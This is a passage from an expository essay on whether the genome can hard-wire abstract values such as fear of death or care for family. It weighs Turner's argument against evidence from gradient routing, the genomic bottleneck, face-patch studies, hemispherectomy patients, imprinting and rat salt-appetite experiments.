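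The reader who chose the second option also had a particular meaning of "copy" in mind. He thought the human method might well work in current neural networks, but he worried that it would stop working in a system much more capable than people, because such a system might divide up the world in ways that are strange to us. A method could therefore fall under the first option for the networks of 2022 and the second for their successors.

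### Turner's changing estimate

Turner attached probabilities to his view and changed them several times.

| When | Probability | What he gave it to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | under 4% | Evolution produced a circuit that checks whether its owner is thinking about other people | Selection had many tries, but each proposed circuit seemed far-fetched |
| Soon afterwards | about 8% | The genome accesses several interesting mental events | A conversation with Richard Ngo |
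| 29 August 2022 | 3% | The same | Partly Lehrman's argument about pecking chicks |
| 21 October 2024 | 30% | The same | The discovery of gradient routing |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the others, although Turner treats the figures as one series. He doesn't record what Ngo said to change his mind. Even at 8 per cent, he thought it highly implausible that the genome accesses most such events. Lehrman's argument, which Turner knew from a blog comment about it, supports him only weakly.

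The last change was much bigger. Turner's probability rose from 3 per cent to 30 per cent, which is a change in odds from about 1 to 32 to 3 to 7, or about fourteenfold. Lehrman's argument had changed the odds by less than a factor of three.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which Turner co-authored, describes the method behind the change. When a network makes an error in training, the algorithm sends a correction backwards through it to work out how to adjust each weight. Gradient routing multiplies that correction by a number, usually 0 or 1, which the designer chooses for each kind of example and each part of the network. A 1 lets the correction through and a 0 blocks it. The designer can thus decide which examples change which parts of the network, without changing how the network computes its outputs.

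In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 303 million adjustable numbers. Each layer of such a model reads a list of numbers, adds to it and passes it on. During training, whenever the next word was "California", the researchers blocked corrections to every entry in the list except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely associated with "California", and then with words such as "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had never blocked corrections for those words. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

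Another experiment comes close to Turner's tree counter. Researchers trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which contained words such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", and routed selected words from those stories to a set of extra neurons. Deleting the neurons after training removed much of the model's ability with such stories. When only some of the relevant stories were labelled, this worked better than retraining the model without the labelled ones.

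These results undermine the second premise as a general claim about learning. A designer who controls training in this way can choose where a network will represent a concept before the network learns it. Turner concluded that a genome might do something similar by steering what the brain learns into particular areas of cortex, though he said it wasn't clear that the human genome can or does.

Cloud and colleagues could recognise the word "California" in the training text, whereas a genome would need a built-in cue to trigger the steering of learning. A face or a smell might serve as the cue for family, but there is no obvious cue for death. The method is also coarse. A circuit that read the California entry would probably respond to Texas as well, and so would fail Turner's test of firing for only one concept. The jump to 30 per cent is understandable if the question is whether concepts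 can have roughly predictable locations, but it is harder to justify for a circuit that detects thoughts of death.

A later review criticised Turner's essay for ignoring control systems that evolved before the cortex and might give the genome access to learned concepts through signals from the body. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these systems and that the genome might well have more access than he had supposed, but he still asked for evidence that it reaches abstract concepts.

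### Fearing death without a built-in fear of death

Death was Turner's main example, but people might come to fear it even if the genome didn't specify that fear. Someone who wants to see her daughter grow up, finish a novel and go on eating good dinners has reason to avoid dying, because death would prevent all three. Philosophers would call this an *instrumental* aversion, one that derives from other desires.

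A person has reason to avoid death without giving it a separate negative value, as long as she wants the rest of her life and understands that she would lose it by dying. Let V be the value of everything she expects from the rest of her life. A probability p of dying now reduces that expected value by p × V. If she expects 40 more years with 16 waking hours a day, V is 233,600 waking hours. Running across a busy road with a one-in-a-million chance of being killed then loses her about 14 minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing to save one minute.

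One defender of Turner's view said that he would hate his arm to turn into a balloon animal because he can work out the consequences, even though no ancestor ever faced this. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* argued similarly that a dead person has the least possible power to do anything, so anyone who learns what death is will immediately judge it very bad. Byrnes also doubts that humans have an innate fear of death, though he leaves open that genes could produce one indirectly through learning.

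Turner's defender also cited children, who often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. He argued that if the aversion to death were hard-coded, children would have it as soon as they acquired the concept. But the derived account predicts much the same thing, since a child who understands that death ends everything she enjoys should dislike the idea at once. If she doesn't mind it, the most likely reason on either account is that she hasn't fully understood it yet.

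The derived account would also explain why people seek power, since money and influence help with almost any goal. It explains anger at cheats less well, because people often punish a cheat even when they lose more by doing so than they could hope to gain.

It also has to assume the other desires without explaining them. The woman avoids death partly for her daughter's sake, and care for family is also on Turner's list. The critic who chose the second option conceded that fear of death might derive from other fears and wants, but pointed out that many of those are also abstract and that the genome might anchor some of them directly.

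The calculation also doesn't explain what the fear feels like. Some people panic at the thought of no longer existing, with cold hands and a knot in the stomach, even when they are safe at home. Missing a flight would also frustrate a person's plans, but the thought of it rarely has this effect. Perhaps the difference is that death is a much greater loss. Or the brain may have learned to associate the thought of dying with innate reactions to danger, so that the thought triggers them. In that case, innate circuitry contributes to the fear without detecting the concept of death.

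In *My attitude towards death* (2022), Ngo describes people who lost a long-standing fear of death, usually because meditation, drugs or a philosophical argument had changed their idea of what makes someone the same person over time. He isn't sure whether they corrected a factual mistake or changed their values, and finds both answers a bit weird. The derived account has trouble with at least some of these cases. A mother who comes to believe that there is no lasting self would still leave her daughter to grow up without her if she died. If she wants to be there as her daughter grows up as much as she did before, but no longer fears death, her fear can't have come only from that wish.

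## How much of the brain is laid out before learning

Turner's first two premises are claims about brains, so neuroscience can test them. The first would be doubtful if babies were born with concepts such as death, and the second if every brain stored a given concept in the same cells. The size of the genome roughly limits how many concepts could be inborn or stored in the same cells in every brain.

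### A list that doesn't fit

The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can carry at most 6.2 billion bits, a little under a gigabyte. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared this capacity with what a complete wiring list for the brain would need. He took the brain to have 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 *synapses* (connections) each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. An entry in the list has to pick out one target neuron from 10¹¹, and that takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list therefore needs

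10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The list is too long for the genome even if the assumptions change a good deal. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so suppose each one could choose only among the nearest 10,000 cells. Specifying a target would then take about 13 bits, and the list would still be over 200,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per synapse, but the genome would still be too small by a factor of about 16,000, even if all of it were devoted to the brain.

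A genome can be large enough to list every connection in a small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table recording whether each pair is connected takes 302², or about 91,000, bits. Its genome could hold that table 2,000 times over. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

A human genome can't list every synapse, but it can contain rules. A short rule such as "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size, and can do so identically in every brain. *Lost in translation* concludes from the genome's limited capacity that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, but that limit alone doesn't establish this.

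Another of Zador's short examples gives the rules of Go and specifies whichever network plays it best. The resulting network is far more interesting than the grid, but it is produced by learning. The calculation therefore doesn't show how much of the brain learns from scratch, because the genome has room for either compact wiring rules that grow a nearly finished brain or a good learning algorithm for a brain that starts out random.

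Limited storage also doesn't explain why a genome couldn't specify a fear of death. Listing 1,000 chosen cortical neurons to wire to the hypothalamus would take 37,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the genome. The difficulty Turner raises is that nobody knows which 1,000 neurons to list, and natural selection has no way to pick them out.

### Animals that hardly need to learn

Zador thinks that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. He argued that many animals don't have time to learn, however good their learning algorithm. Spiders are born ready to hunt, a colt can walk within hours, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. He was responding to many AI researchers who suspected that children learn so quickly because the brain has an undiscovered learning algorithm.

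Deer mice provide a cleaner test because experimenters can swap the parents. Closely related species dig burrows with tunnels of very different length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species will survive that month, and they will breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it leads to better performance in the end, as it may when surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal could evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it would have to learn where the local groves are.

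This is good evidence against a completely blank brain, but Turner never claimed that it was blank. A rat's innate dislike of fox urine can start from its smell receptors, and a mouse that takes cover from a looming shape can rely on a dark patch growing on its retina. Both signals arrive at predictable places. Byrnes's division of the brain would place the circuits for such reactions mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so they are compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch. The deer mice are harder to explain by a single cue, but a mouse can dig a long tunnel without having a concept of a tunnel.

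Zador agrees with part of Turner's conclusion. He writes that the genome doesn't encode representations or behaviours directly, only wiring rules from which they develop. He differs from Turner mainly in how much he expects those rules to produce before an animal has any experience.

### Growing a trained network from a small genome

Zador called the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the *genomic bottleneck*. He and three colleagues later built an algorithm to find out how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck, described in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). A large neural network performs a task, and a much smaller one, which represents the genome, only supplies the large network's weights.

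It does this from labels. In the experiment on handwritten digits, every unit of the large network has a label of ten binary digits. Hidden unit 37, for example, would be 0000100101. For a pixel, five digits give its horizontal position and five its vertical position. The small network reads the labels of two units and returns the strength of the connection between them:

ŵᵢⱼ = G(bᵢ, bⱼ),

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the two labels and G is the small network. The researchers compare the digits to molecular tags on the surface of growing neurons, which help determine which cells connect.

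Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights from the pairs of labels. It has too few adjustable numbers to memorise them all, so it has to find regularities.
3. Replace all the large network's weights with the approximations from the small one.
4. Train the large network a little more from there, then go back to step 2.

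For the digits, the researchers ran this loop 500 times, with 10,000 images in each round. They aimed to minimize J = E₀(G) + γH(G), where E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the small network, and γ sets how much size matters relative to error. In practice, they chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

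The table gives results for two image sets with ten categories each, so a network with random weights would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Images | Weights and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
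| Colour photographs (aeroplanes, cats and so on) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the second row, the "genome" consists of 613 numbers. When the researchers shuffled the weights that a small network had produced, the large network's performance fell to chance, so its ability depended on where each weight went, not only on the overall distribution of weights. The method also worked for the video game BeamRider, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold played its first few games almost as well as a fully trained one.

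So a compact set of instructions can build a network that recognises a category before it has seen an example, which challenges any claim that recognition must always be learned. But the conditions were very favourable. The researchers had fixed in advance which output unit stood for which digit, and both that assignment and the look of the digits stayed the same in all 500 rounds. Natural selection might have similar conditions for recognising snakes, but not for recognising the face of a particular girl's brother. The algorithm also writes what the large network has learned back into the genome, which natural selection can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, though they think the net effect is similar to that of Darwinian evolution.

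The compression is also far less than 600,000-fold. The researchers point out that the smallest possible genome grows very slowly with the size of the network, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need labels of 37 digits. A small genome could therefore assign a weight to every pair of neurons in a human brain, but this doesn't show whether those weights would be any good.

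On a new task, recognising clothing, a network built from the digit genome learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph genome did better. When it was used to set only the first layer of a network that then learned to read house numbers, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the training images, against 4.8 with a copy of the uncompressed layer. Setting only the last two layers from the genome made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers of such networks tend to pick up features that are useful for many kinds of image, while the last layers are specific to the categories in the training set. If brains are similar, laying out early vision before learning would help more than laying out concepts that differ from one life to the next.

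### Coordinates in the cortex

Even if experience has to supply a concept, the genome might still determine where in the brain it ends up. In his dispute with Turner's side, Geoffrey Miller cited maps of gene activity that show complicated patterns across the cortex, which he thought were very far from random initialisation. A reader replied that most individual synapses are random at birth, although the genome obviously sets the broad outlines of the wiring. Both could be right, since the genome could set the cortex's large-scale layout without specifying each synapse.

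In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever suggested how evolution could use the brain's layout to specify what people care about. He could easily imagine a genome connecting the cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, to the sense of smell. He found it much harder to imagine one that makes a person care about the result of a computation spread over a large part of the brain. But neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons, so cells that work together, such as those for speech, have to sit together in a region, and each region is in roughly the same place in everyone. Evolution might therefore have hard-coded something like a region's "GPS coordinates" and made people care whenever the cells there are active.

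Sutskever then rejected his own idea. He said that people who had half their brain removed as children still have all their brain regions, crowded into one hemisphere. If regions can move, evolution can't have relied on fixed coordinates. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, had just raised the case of people born blind, in whom other senses take over cortex that normally handles sight. Turner had used the same case in 2022 to argue against a circuit that finds the concept of a person by its position. Both objections depend on how far regions move, which researchers have measured.

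### Faces felt by hand

The best-studied region of this kind is the *fusiform face area*, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. If it formed through years of looking at faces, people blind from birth shouldn't have one, or at least not in the same place.

In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (2020), Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues scanned people's brains while they felt 3D-printed faces and other shapes with their hands. The sample was 15 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people, according to Discover Magazine's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*. The blind participants had a patch of brain that responded selectively to faces, and it was in the same area as in sighted people. In seven of them, the patch also responded more to sounds people make with their faces, such as laughing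 and chewing, than to other sounds.

Other experiments have had at least partly similar results. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports on 14 people born blind who listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Activity in a brain region that normally handles vision differed reliably among the four categories. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained blind adults with a device that turns images into sound, and found that the fusiform region came to respond more to faces than to other images presented this way. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, obtained a similar result with schematic faces, though they report it for the left side of the brain. Results with voices have been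 less consistent, so the region may respond to the shape of a face rather than to anything that identifies a person.

These findings weaken Turner's objection from blindness. Faces are an important part of how people recognise one another, and the brain region that responds to them seems to be in nearly the same place in people born blind as in sighted people. A circuit aimed at that region could therefore work in both groups. But the concept of a person covers more than faces, since it also has to apply to a friend on the telephone.

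### Monkeys that never saw a face

Blind participants have felt their own faces and probably those of their families, so these studies don't test what happens without any experience of faces. Researchers can't ethically raise a child without that experience, but they have raised monkeys without it.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, hand-raised three macaques in a curtained-off part of a monkey room, where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Staff played with them several times a day, wearing welders' masks to hide their faces. Four others grew up among monkeys. By 200 days of age, the normally raised animals had four or five face patches, which appeared in the same places at every scan. The deprived animals had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, in those places or elsewhere.

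The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex looked normal, with regions for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand regions were larger than those of the other monkeys, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202. When both groups saw 19 pictures that contained faces and hands, the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces. The deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, which had been the most interesting moving things in their world.

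The face is the visual concept one would most expect to be innate in a social animal, so the result strongly supports Turner's first premise. If a macaque's cortex needs experience to develop a region for faces, it is hard to believe that a human cortex comes with a concept of death or fraud.

Yet the normal monkeys' face patches all formed in the same places, so something must determine where they form. Arcaro and colleagues think it is a map of the retina, which is already present throughout the visual cortex at birth. Cells in one part of this map respond to the centre of the visual field, and cells in other parts to its edges. A young monkey looks straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the cells for central vision, which gradually become selective for them. Scenes fill the whole field, and the cells that become selective for scenes are in parts of the map that represent the edges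 of the visual field.

On this account, a region can have a predictable location without an innate template for what it will represent. Reading supports the idea. People who can read have a region for text in much the same place as other readers do, although writing is far too recent for a region to have evolved for it.

Scans of young monkeys make it less likely that the deprived monkeys were born with face patches and lost them because they never saw a face. Had that happened, their genomes would have specified the location after all, as a defender of innate face regions could argue. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four infants that lived with their mothers, with scans of two beginning at ten days old. Their face patches weren't there at birth and emerged over the first five or six months. As early as one month, some areas responded more to faces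 than to scenes, but they responded just as strongly to other objects as to faces. Arcaro and colleagues add that a predisposition which disappears without faces is hard to distinguish from learning. That is fair, but it also means that their experiment can't completely rule out such a predisposition.

Researchers also disagree about whether the deprived monkeys could tell faces apart. An earlier experiment by Sugita also raised monkeys without faces, and *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* cites it as evidence that such monkeys can. Arcaro and colleagues reexamined Sugita's statistics and found that neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces nor their ability to discriminate them was significant. The paper on the artificial network suggests another explanation for any ability they had. Its network developed units selective for faces although its training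 images contained no faces, presumably because features learned from other objects were good enough to pick faces out. In monkeys, however, such features don't seem to produce a normal face region. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the deprived macaques' face regions never became as strong as those of normally raised animals, even after the macaques eventually saw faces.

The monkeys needed to see faces to develop face patches, but the blind people didn't. This may be partly because blind people learn about faces by touch and hearing, while the monkeys learned mainly about hands. That can't be the whole explanation, because the monkeys could presumably feel their own faces. The blind participants' face patch also formed in the usual place even though they never looked straight at anything, which is hard to explain with the retinal map. Ratan Murty and colleagues think that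 a patch's long-range connections to the rest of the brain may determine where it forms. In their study, these connections followed a similar pattern in blind and sighted people, and the pattern predicted which cells would respond to faces.

Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019), in *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, doubt that any developmental programme is specific to faces, and argue that the general rules of cortical development are enough to explain the face network. Those rules could include how long-range connections are laid out. The genome would then guide face processing to a particular place in the cortex without containing any description of a face.

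### Living with one hemisphere

Sutskever thought people who had lost a hemisphere were an even stronger counterexample than blind people. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied four adults who had had one hemisphere surgically removed or disconnected to treat epilepsy. Three had lost the right hemisphere and one the left, at ages from 3 months to 20 years. They reported some difficulties in everyday social life, such as having few friends, but they laughed at jokes and made small talk. None showed consistently impaired social or emotional abilities on the tests.

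Participants with one remaining hemisphere watched a short Pixar cartoon in the scanner. The cartoon is known to engage two networks of brain regions. One is active when people think about what others believe, want or feel, and the other when they think about others' bodily states, such as pain. The researchers measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together, and compared the results with those of four matched adults and 33 people from an earlier study. Both networks looked surprisingly typical in the remaining hemisphere and were as distinct from each other as usual.

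This is weaker evidence against fixed coordinates than Sutskever took it to be. Most of the brain's large networks have matching parts on the left and right, so if a surgeon removes the right-hand part, the left-hand part is still in its usual place. If the genome marked the same spot in each hemisphere, the surgery would remove one marked spot and leave the other. Kliemann and colleagues also mention earlier work that scanned people with one hemisphere while they rested and found that the layout of their networks resembled the typical one. Language is a better example for Sutskever, because in most people it depends mainly on the left hemisphere, so if that hemisphere is lost early, language has to develop on the right.

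Still, the layout wasn't exactly the same. Kliemann and colleagues attribute the typical networks to "idiosyncratic reorganization" of activity in the cortex, meaning that each patient's brain had adapted in its own way. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) reports changes even in a man who lost the use of a hemisphere in middle age after a stroke. Six years later, all seven of the networks examined in his healthy hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than in 20 healthy people. One man and four epilepsy patients are too few to show how much reorganisation is normal after such an operation.

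In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied hemispheres that surgeons had disconnected but left in place. They report that an isolated hemisphere keeps the activity of the default-mode network, a set of regions that is usually most active when a person is at rest. A hemisphere can apparently maintain at least one of its large networks without exchanging signals with the other hemisphere.

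### From a region to a concept

Sutskever may have given up too soon on the idea that brain regions have predictable locations. The face patch forms in the same part of the brain in people who have never seen a face, and networks for thinking about other minds keep their typical organisation after the loss of half the cortex. But a predictable location isn't enough to make a person care about her family.

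If the genome rewarded activity in the network for thinking about others' minds, a woman would be rewarded when she helped her sister, but also when she followed a television plot or worked out what a rival was planning. Kliemann's participants activated that network by watching a cartoon. The face patch has the same limitation, since it responds to faces in general, not just relatives' faces.

Brain scans can make locations look more precise than they are. Each measurement in Kliemann's scans covered a cube 2.5 millimetres wide, or about 16 cubic millimetres. At thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre, that combines the activity of tens of thousands of cells or more. Two sisters could show activity in the same place when they see their brother without having matching cells that respond to him.

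A brain region can be predictable even when what each of its cells represents is not. An example is the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. As a rat explores, each of its *place cells* becomes active in one particular spot, or in a few. Zador notes that the tendency to form such cells is innate, and a map appears the first time that young rats explore an open space outside the nest. But which cell represents which spot depends on experience, and new assignments form whenever the rat enters a new environment. A rat genome can therefore provide for a map in the hippocampus, but it can't contain an instruction to reward the cell that represents a corner with food.

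The storage calculation gives an idea of how much a predictable region helps. Shuvaev and colleagues put the human cortex at about 10¹⁰ neurons, so picking out one of them takes about 33 bits. If the genome can narrow the search to a thousandth of the cortex, it has supplied 10 of those bits, and 23 remain for each cell. The genome would have to supply all 33 bits for a fixed wire, but only the first 10 for a circuit that can learn which cells to take input from. That circuit would also have a thousandth as many candidates to sort through as it would in the whole cortex.

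## How a built-in detector can train a learned one

A circuit that learns which cells to take input from needs a signal that indicates whether it has the right ones. Byrnes proposes that the genome builds a crude *innate detector* for some cue, and that the detector's output trains a second circuit, the *learned predictor*. The predictor takes input from the world model and adjusts its connections until it can predict the detector's output. Its own output travels to the hypothalamus or brainstem along a pathway the genome specified in advance.

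This is the main reply to Turner's third premise, that circuitry fixed before learning can read only from predictable locations. The concept of a mother may form anywhere in the cortex, but the predictor's output always arrives at the same place, so fixed circuitry can read it there, just as it can read a signal from the eye.

The training has to start from a cue because the outcomes that natural selection acts on come too late. A rabbit that learned about foxes only when one caught it would die before it could use what it learned. So evolution, as Marblestone puts it in Asterisk, built "a teacher inside the same brain" as the learner.

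### Imprinting on a mother or a boot

Byrnes works through a simple case in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Newly hatched geese *imprint*: they start to follow a conspicuous object that they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is nearly always their mother, but without her they will settle for another animal, a box or a boot. Byrnes suggests that it happens like this:

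1. A simple image processor in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like.
2. Each time it responds, it sends a training signal to a predictor that the genome has set aside for this purpose. The predictor's connections change so that whatever the gosling is seeing will produce a higher output next time.
3. After the critical period, the training signal stops for good, and the predictor keeps the connections it has.
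4. Fixed circuitry turns the predictor's output into a reward for being near the object, looking at it, and planning to get closer to it.

He thinks this is plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research on imprinting to know whether it is correct.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a single input. Let x be 1 when the cells that represent the mother are active in the gosling's brain, and 0 when they aren't. The predictor's output is wx, where the weight w starts at 0. The target t is 1 when the innate detector responds and 0 when it doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.5, each exposure changes the weight by the rule

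w ← w + 0.5 × (t − wx) × x.

The mother walks past three times, setting off the detector each time.

| Exposure | Output before learning | Error | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The day after the critical period ends, the mother is sitting motionless in the grass. If the detector responds only to moving things, its output is 0. But the gosling can still see her, so x is 1 and the predictor's output is 0.875. The predictor now responds to her even when the detector that trained it does not.

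The rule doesn't depend on where the cells are, so it works just as well in a gosling whose brain represents the mother in different cells.

Suppose an experimenter instead pulls a boot past the gosling three times. The cells that represent the boot end up with a weight of 0.875. When the mother later appears, she scores 0, and the mistake remains because learning has stopped.

The example also shows why learning has to stop. If it continued, every sight of the motionless mother would count as an error, because the detector would output 0 while the predictor's output was high. While the mother slept, the weight would fall from 0.875 to about 0.44 and then to 0.22, and the gosling would lose what it had learned about her.

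A real gosling has many inputs, and the predictor also has to learn which to ignore. Suppose the gosling always sees grass when it sees its mother. After one exposure, grass and mother each have a weight of 0.5. Their combined output is 1, so there is no error left to correct, and grass alone will produce half the response. This changes only if the gosling sees grass without its mother while it is still learning. If the two situations alternate, the weight for grass falls towards 0 and the weight for the mother rises towards 1. The predictor therefore has to learn from times when the detector doesn't respond as well as times when it does.

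### When learning doesn't stop

Byrnes's second example is a small child's fear of strangers, though he doesn't feel strongly that it works this way in people. The innate detector responds to the sight, sound and smell of any adult, and by default this triggers fear. But the fixed circuitry also uses the output of learned predictors, and it doesn't trigger the fear if they predict comfort and safety.

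When a child first meets her uncle, the predictors have no information about him, so she is frightened, and they learn to predict fear the next time she sees him. At the second meeting he stays for an hour and brings out a toy. Nothing bad happens, she relaxes, and the predictors adjust again. By the third meeting they predict a good time, and she runs to the door to greet him.

The detector responds the same way to the uncle and a plumber throughout, but the child treats them differently. She also never has to stop learning, which matters for any value that has to survive changes in a person's concepts. The drawback is that the value can change too, since a few bad visits could bring the fear back.

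### Cannell's proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, reached a similar idea, "correlation-guided proxy matching". Byrnes discusses it in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* and considers it very much on the right track. Cannell supposes that the older parts of the brain contain simple circuits for approximate versions of certain concepts, and that the cortex develops far better circuits for the same concepts as it learns. A simple circuit and its learned counterpart tend to be active at the same time, and this correlation allows the simple circuit to locate the learned one and connect to it. Cannell thinks this is why people still have a separate visual system beneath the cortex, although they depend on the cortex to see.

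The two accounts differ in what happens to the crude built-in detector. In Cannell's account of imprinting, the chick's simple mother detector finds the learned one, which then takes over its job. Byrnes puts a third circuit, the predictor, between the world model and the innate reactions. In his account, the built-in detector stays, and in cases like the fear of strangers it still contributes to the reaction.

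Cannell thought training on the detector's output was a straightforward way to do the matching, but probably incomplete, because a crude detector makes many mistakes. He compared it to training a program to recognise cats using labels from a bad cat detector, when only a fifth of the pictures show cats.

A learned detector can become much more accurate than the built-in one that trains it, depending on the kind of mistakes the built-in one makes. Suppose the built-in detector is shown 1,000 pictures, 200 of them of cats. It labels 160 of the cats and 80 of the other pictures as cats, so a third of the pictures with that label show something else. If these mistakes are haphazard, the learner's best estimate of the chance that a picture has the label is 0.8 for cats and 0.1 for other pictures, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly.

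But if the 80 mistakes are all foxes, and the detector responds to every fox, the learner will treat foxes as cats because nothing in its training distinguishes them. A gosling makes this second kind of mistake with the boot.

Cannell's remedy is to make the learned detector more selective. The cortex builds a general model of what it sees, so the learned detector could respond only to things that closely resemble the examples from the critical period. It would then reject a stuffed toy that would have fooled the crude detector, even if it had never been exposed to one. This protects against false mothers that appear later, but not against one, such as a boot, that was present from the start.

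He also asked Byrnes why the innate detector couldn't be in the amygdala, a structure important for fear, where Byrnes places some of the predictors. Byrnes replied that visual signals are randomly scrambled on a small scale before they reach the amygdala. A learning circuit can still use them because it learns from experience what each input means, but a fixed detector would fail because its wiring assumes that each input always means the same thing. Byrnes therefore accepts the problem Turner describes, but only for the detector, which he puts in the brainstem.

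### Chicks that hatch in the dark

Researchers can test for an innate cue more cleanly in chicks than in people, because a chick can walk soon after hatching and an experimenter can control everything it has seen. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues in Cambridge hatched chicks in darkness and later offered them a choice between a red box and a stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. Chicks that had seen neither object came to prefer the fowl, while those that had spent time with the box learned to approach it.

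The researchers then damaged a small region of the forebrain on both sides. This eliminated the preference for a familiar box but left the preference for the fowl intact. The two preferences therefore depend on at least partly separate brain systems, as a theory with an innate detector and a learned one requires.

The innate preference can be crude. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed a few moving points of light to newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking hen over points that moved at random or as a rigid object, but they were just as attracted to points that moved like the joints of a walking cat. The cue seems to be vertebrate movement, and in the first hours after hatching the nearest vertebrate is usually the mother.

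The learned part is much more sophisticated. Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw in their first week was a virtual shape on a screen, rotating through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks could recognise the shape from angles they had never seen, so they had learned more than a single picture of it. This supports the step in the worked example where the same cells respond to the mother whether she is walking or sitting. Wood took the result as evidence that much of the machinery for recognising objects is present from the start, which makes the chick a doubtful example of a brain that learns from scratch.

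These experiments show that chicks have both a crude innate preference and a precise learned one, but not that a signal from one circuit trains the other. Johnson and the psychologist John Morton proposed a simpler arrangement, in which the innate system only makes the young animal look at the right sort of thing, and a separate system learns about whatever the animal looks at. The gosling's detector would turn its head but send no training signal. The right concept would still get connected without the genome specifying its location, but only if the learning system forms an attachment to anything the animal sees often enough.

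### A lever that meant salt

The best evidence for a separate predictor comes from rats. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a cage where a lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube then squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Rats find this disgusting, and they soon learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

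After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day the salt lever appeared again, this time without salt. The first time it appeared that day, the rats went over to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They approached the sugar lever about as often as before and still almost completely ignored the third lever.

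If the rats had learned only how good or bad each lever's outcome had been, they would have kept avoiding the salt lever, because nothing pleasant had ever followed it, until they tasted salt while short of it. Instead, their behaviour towards the lever changed before the researchers gave them salt again, which they then enjoyed. A few days after their salt levels returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less.

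Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula from an earlier model. If one ignores events further in the future, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ,

where r is its learned value and κ depends on the state of the body. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1. In a normal rat κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the lever repels it. If salt shortage raises κ to 10, the pull becomes −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, using natural logarithms, and the lever attracts it.

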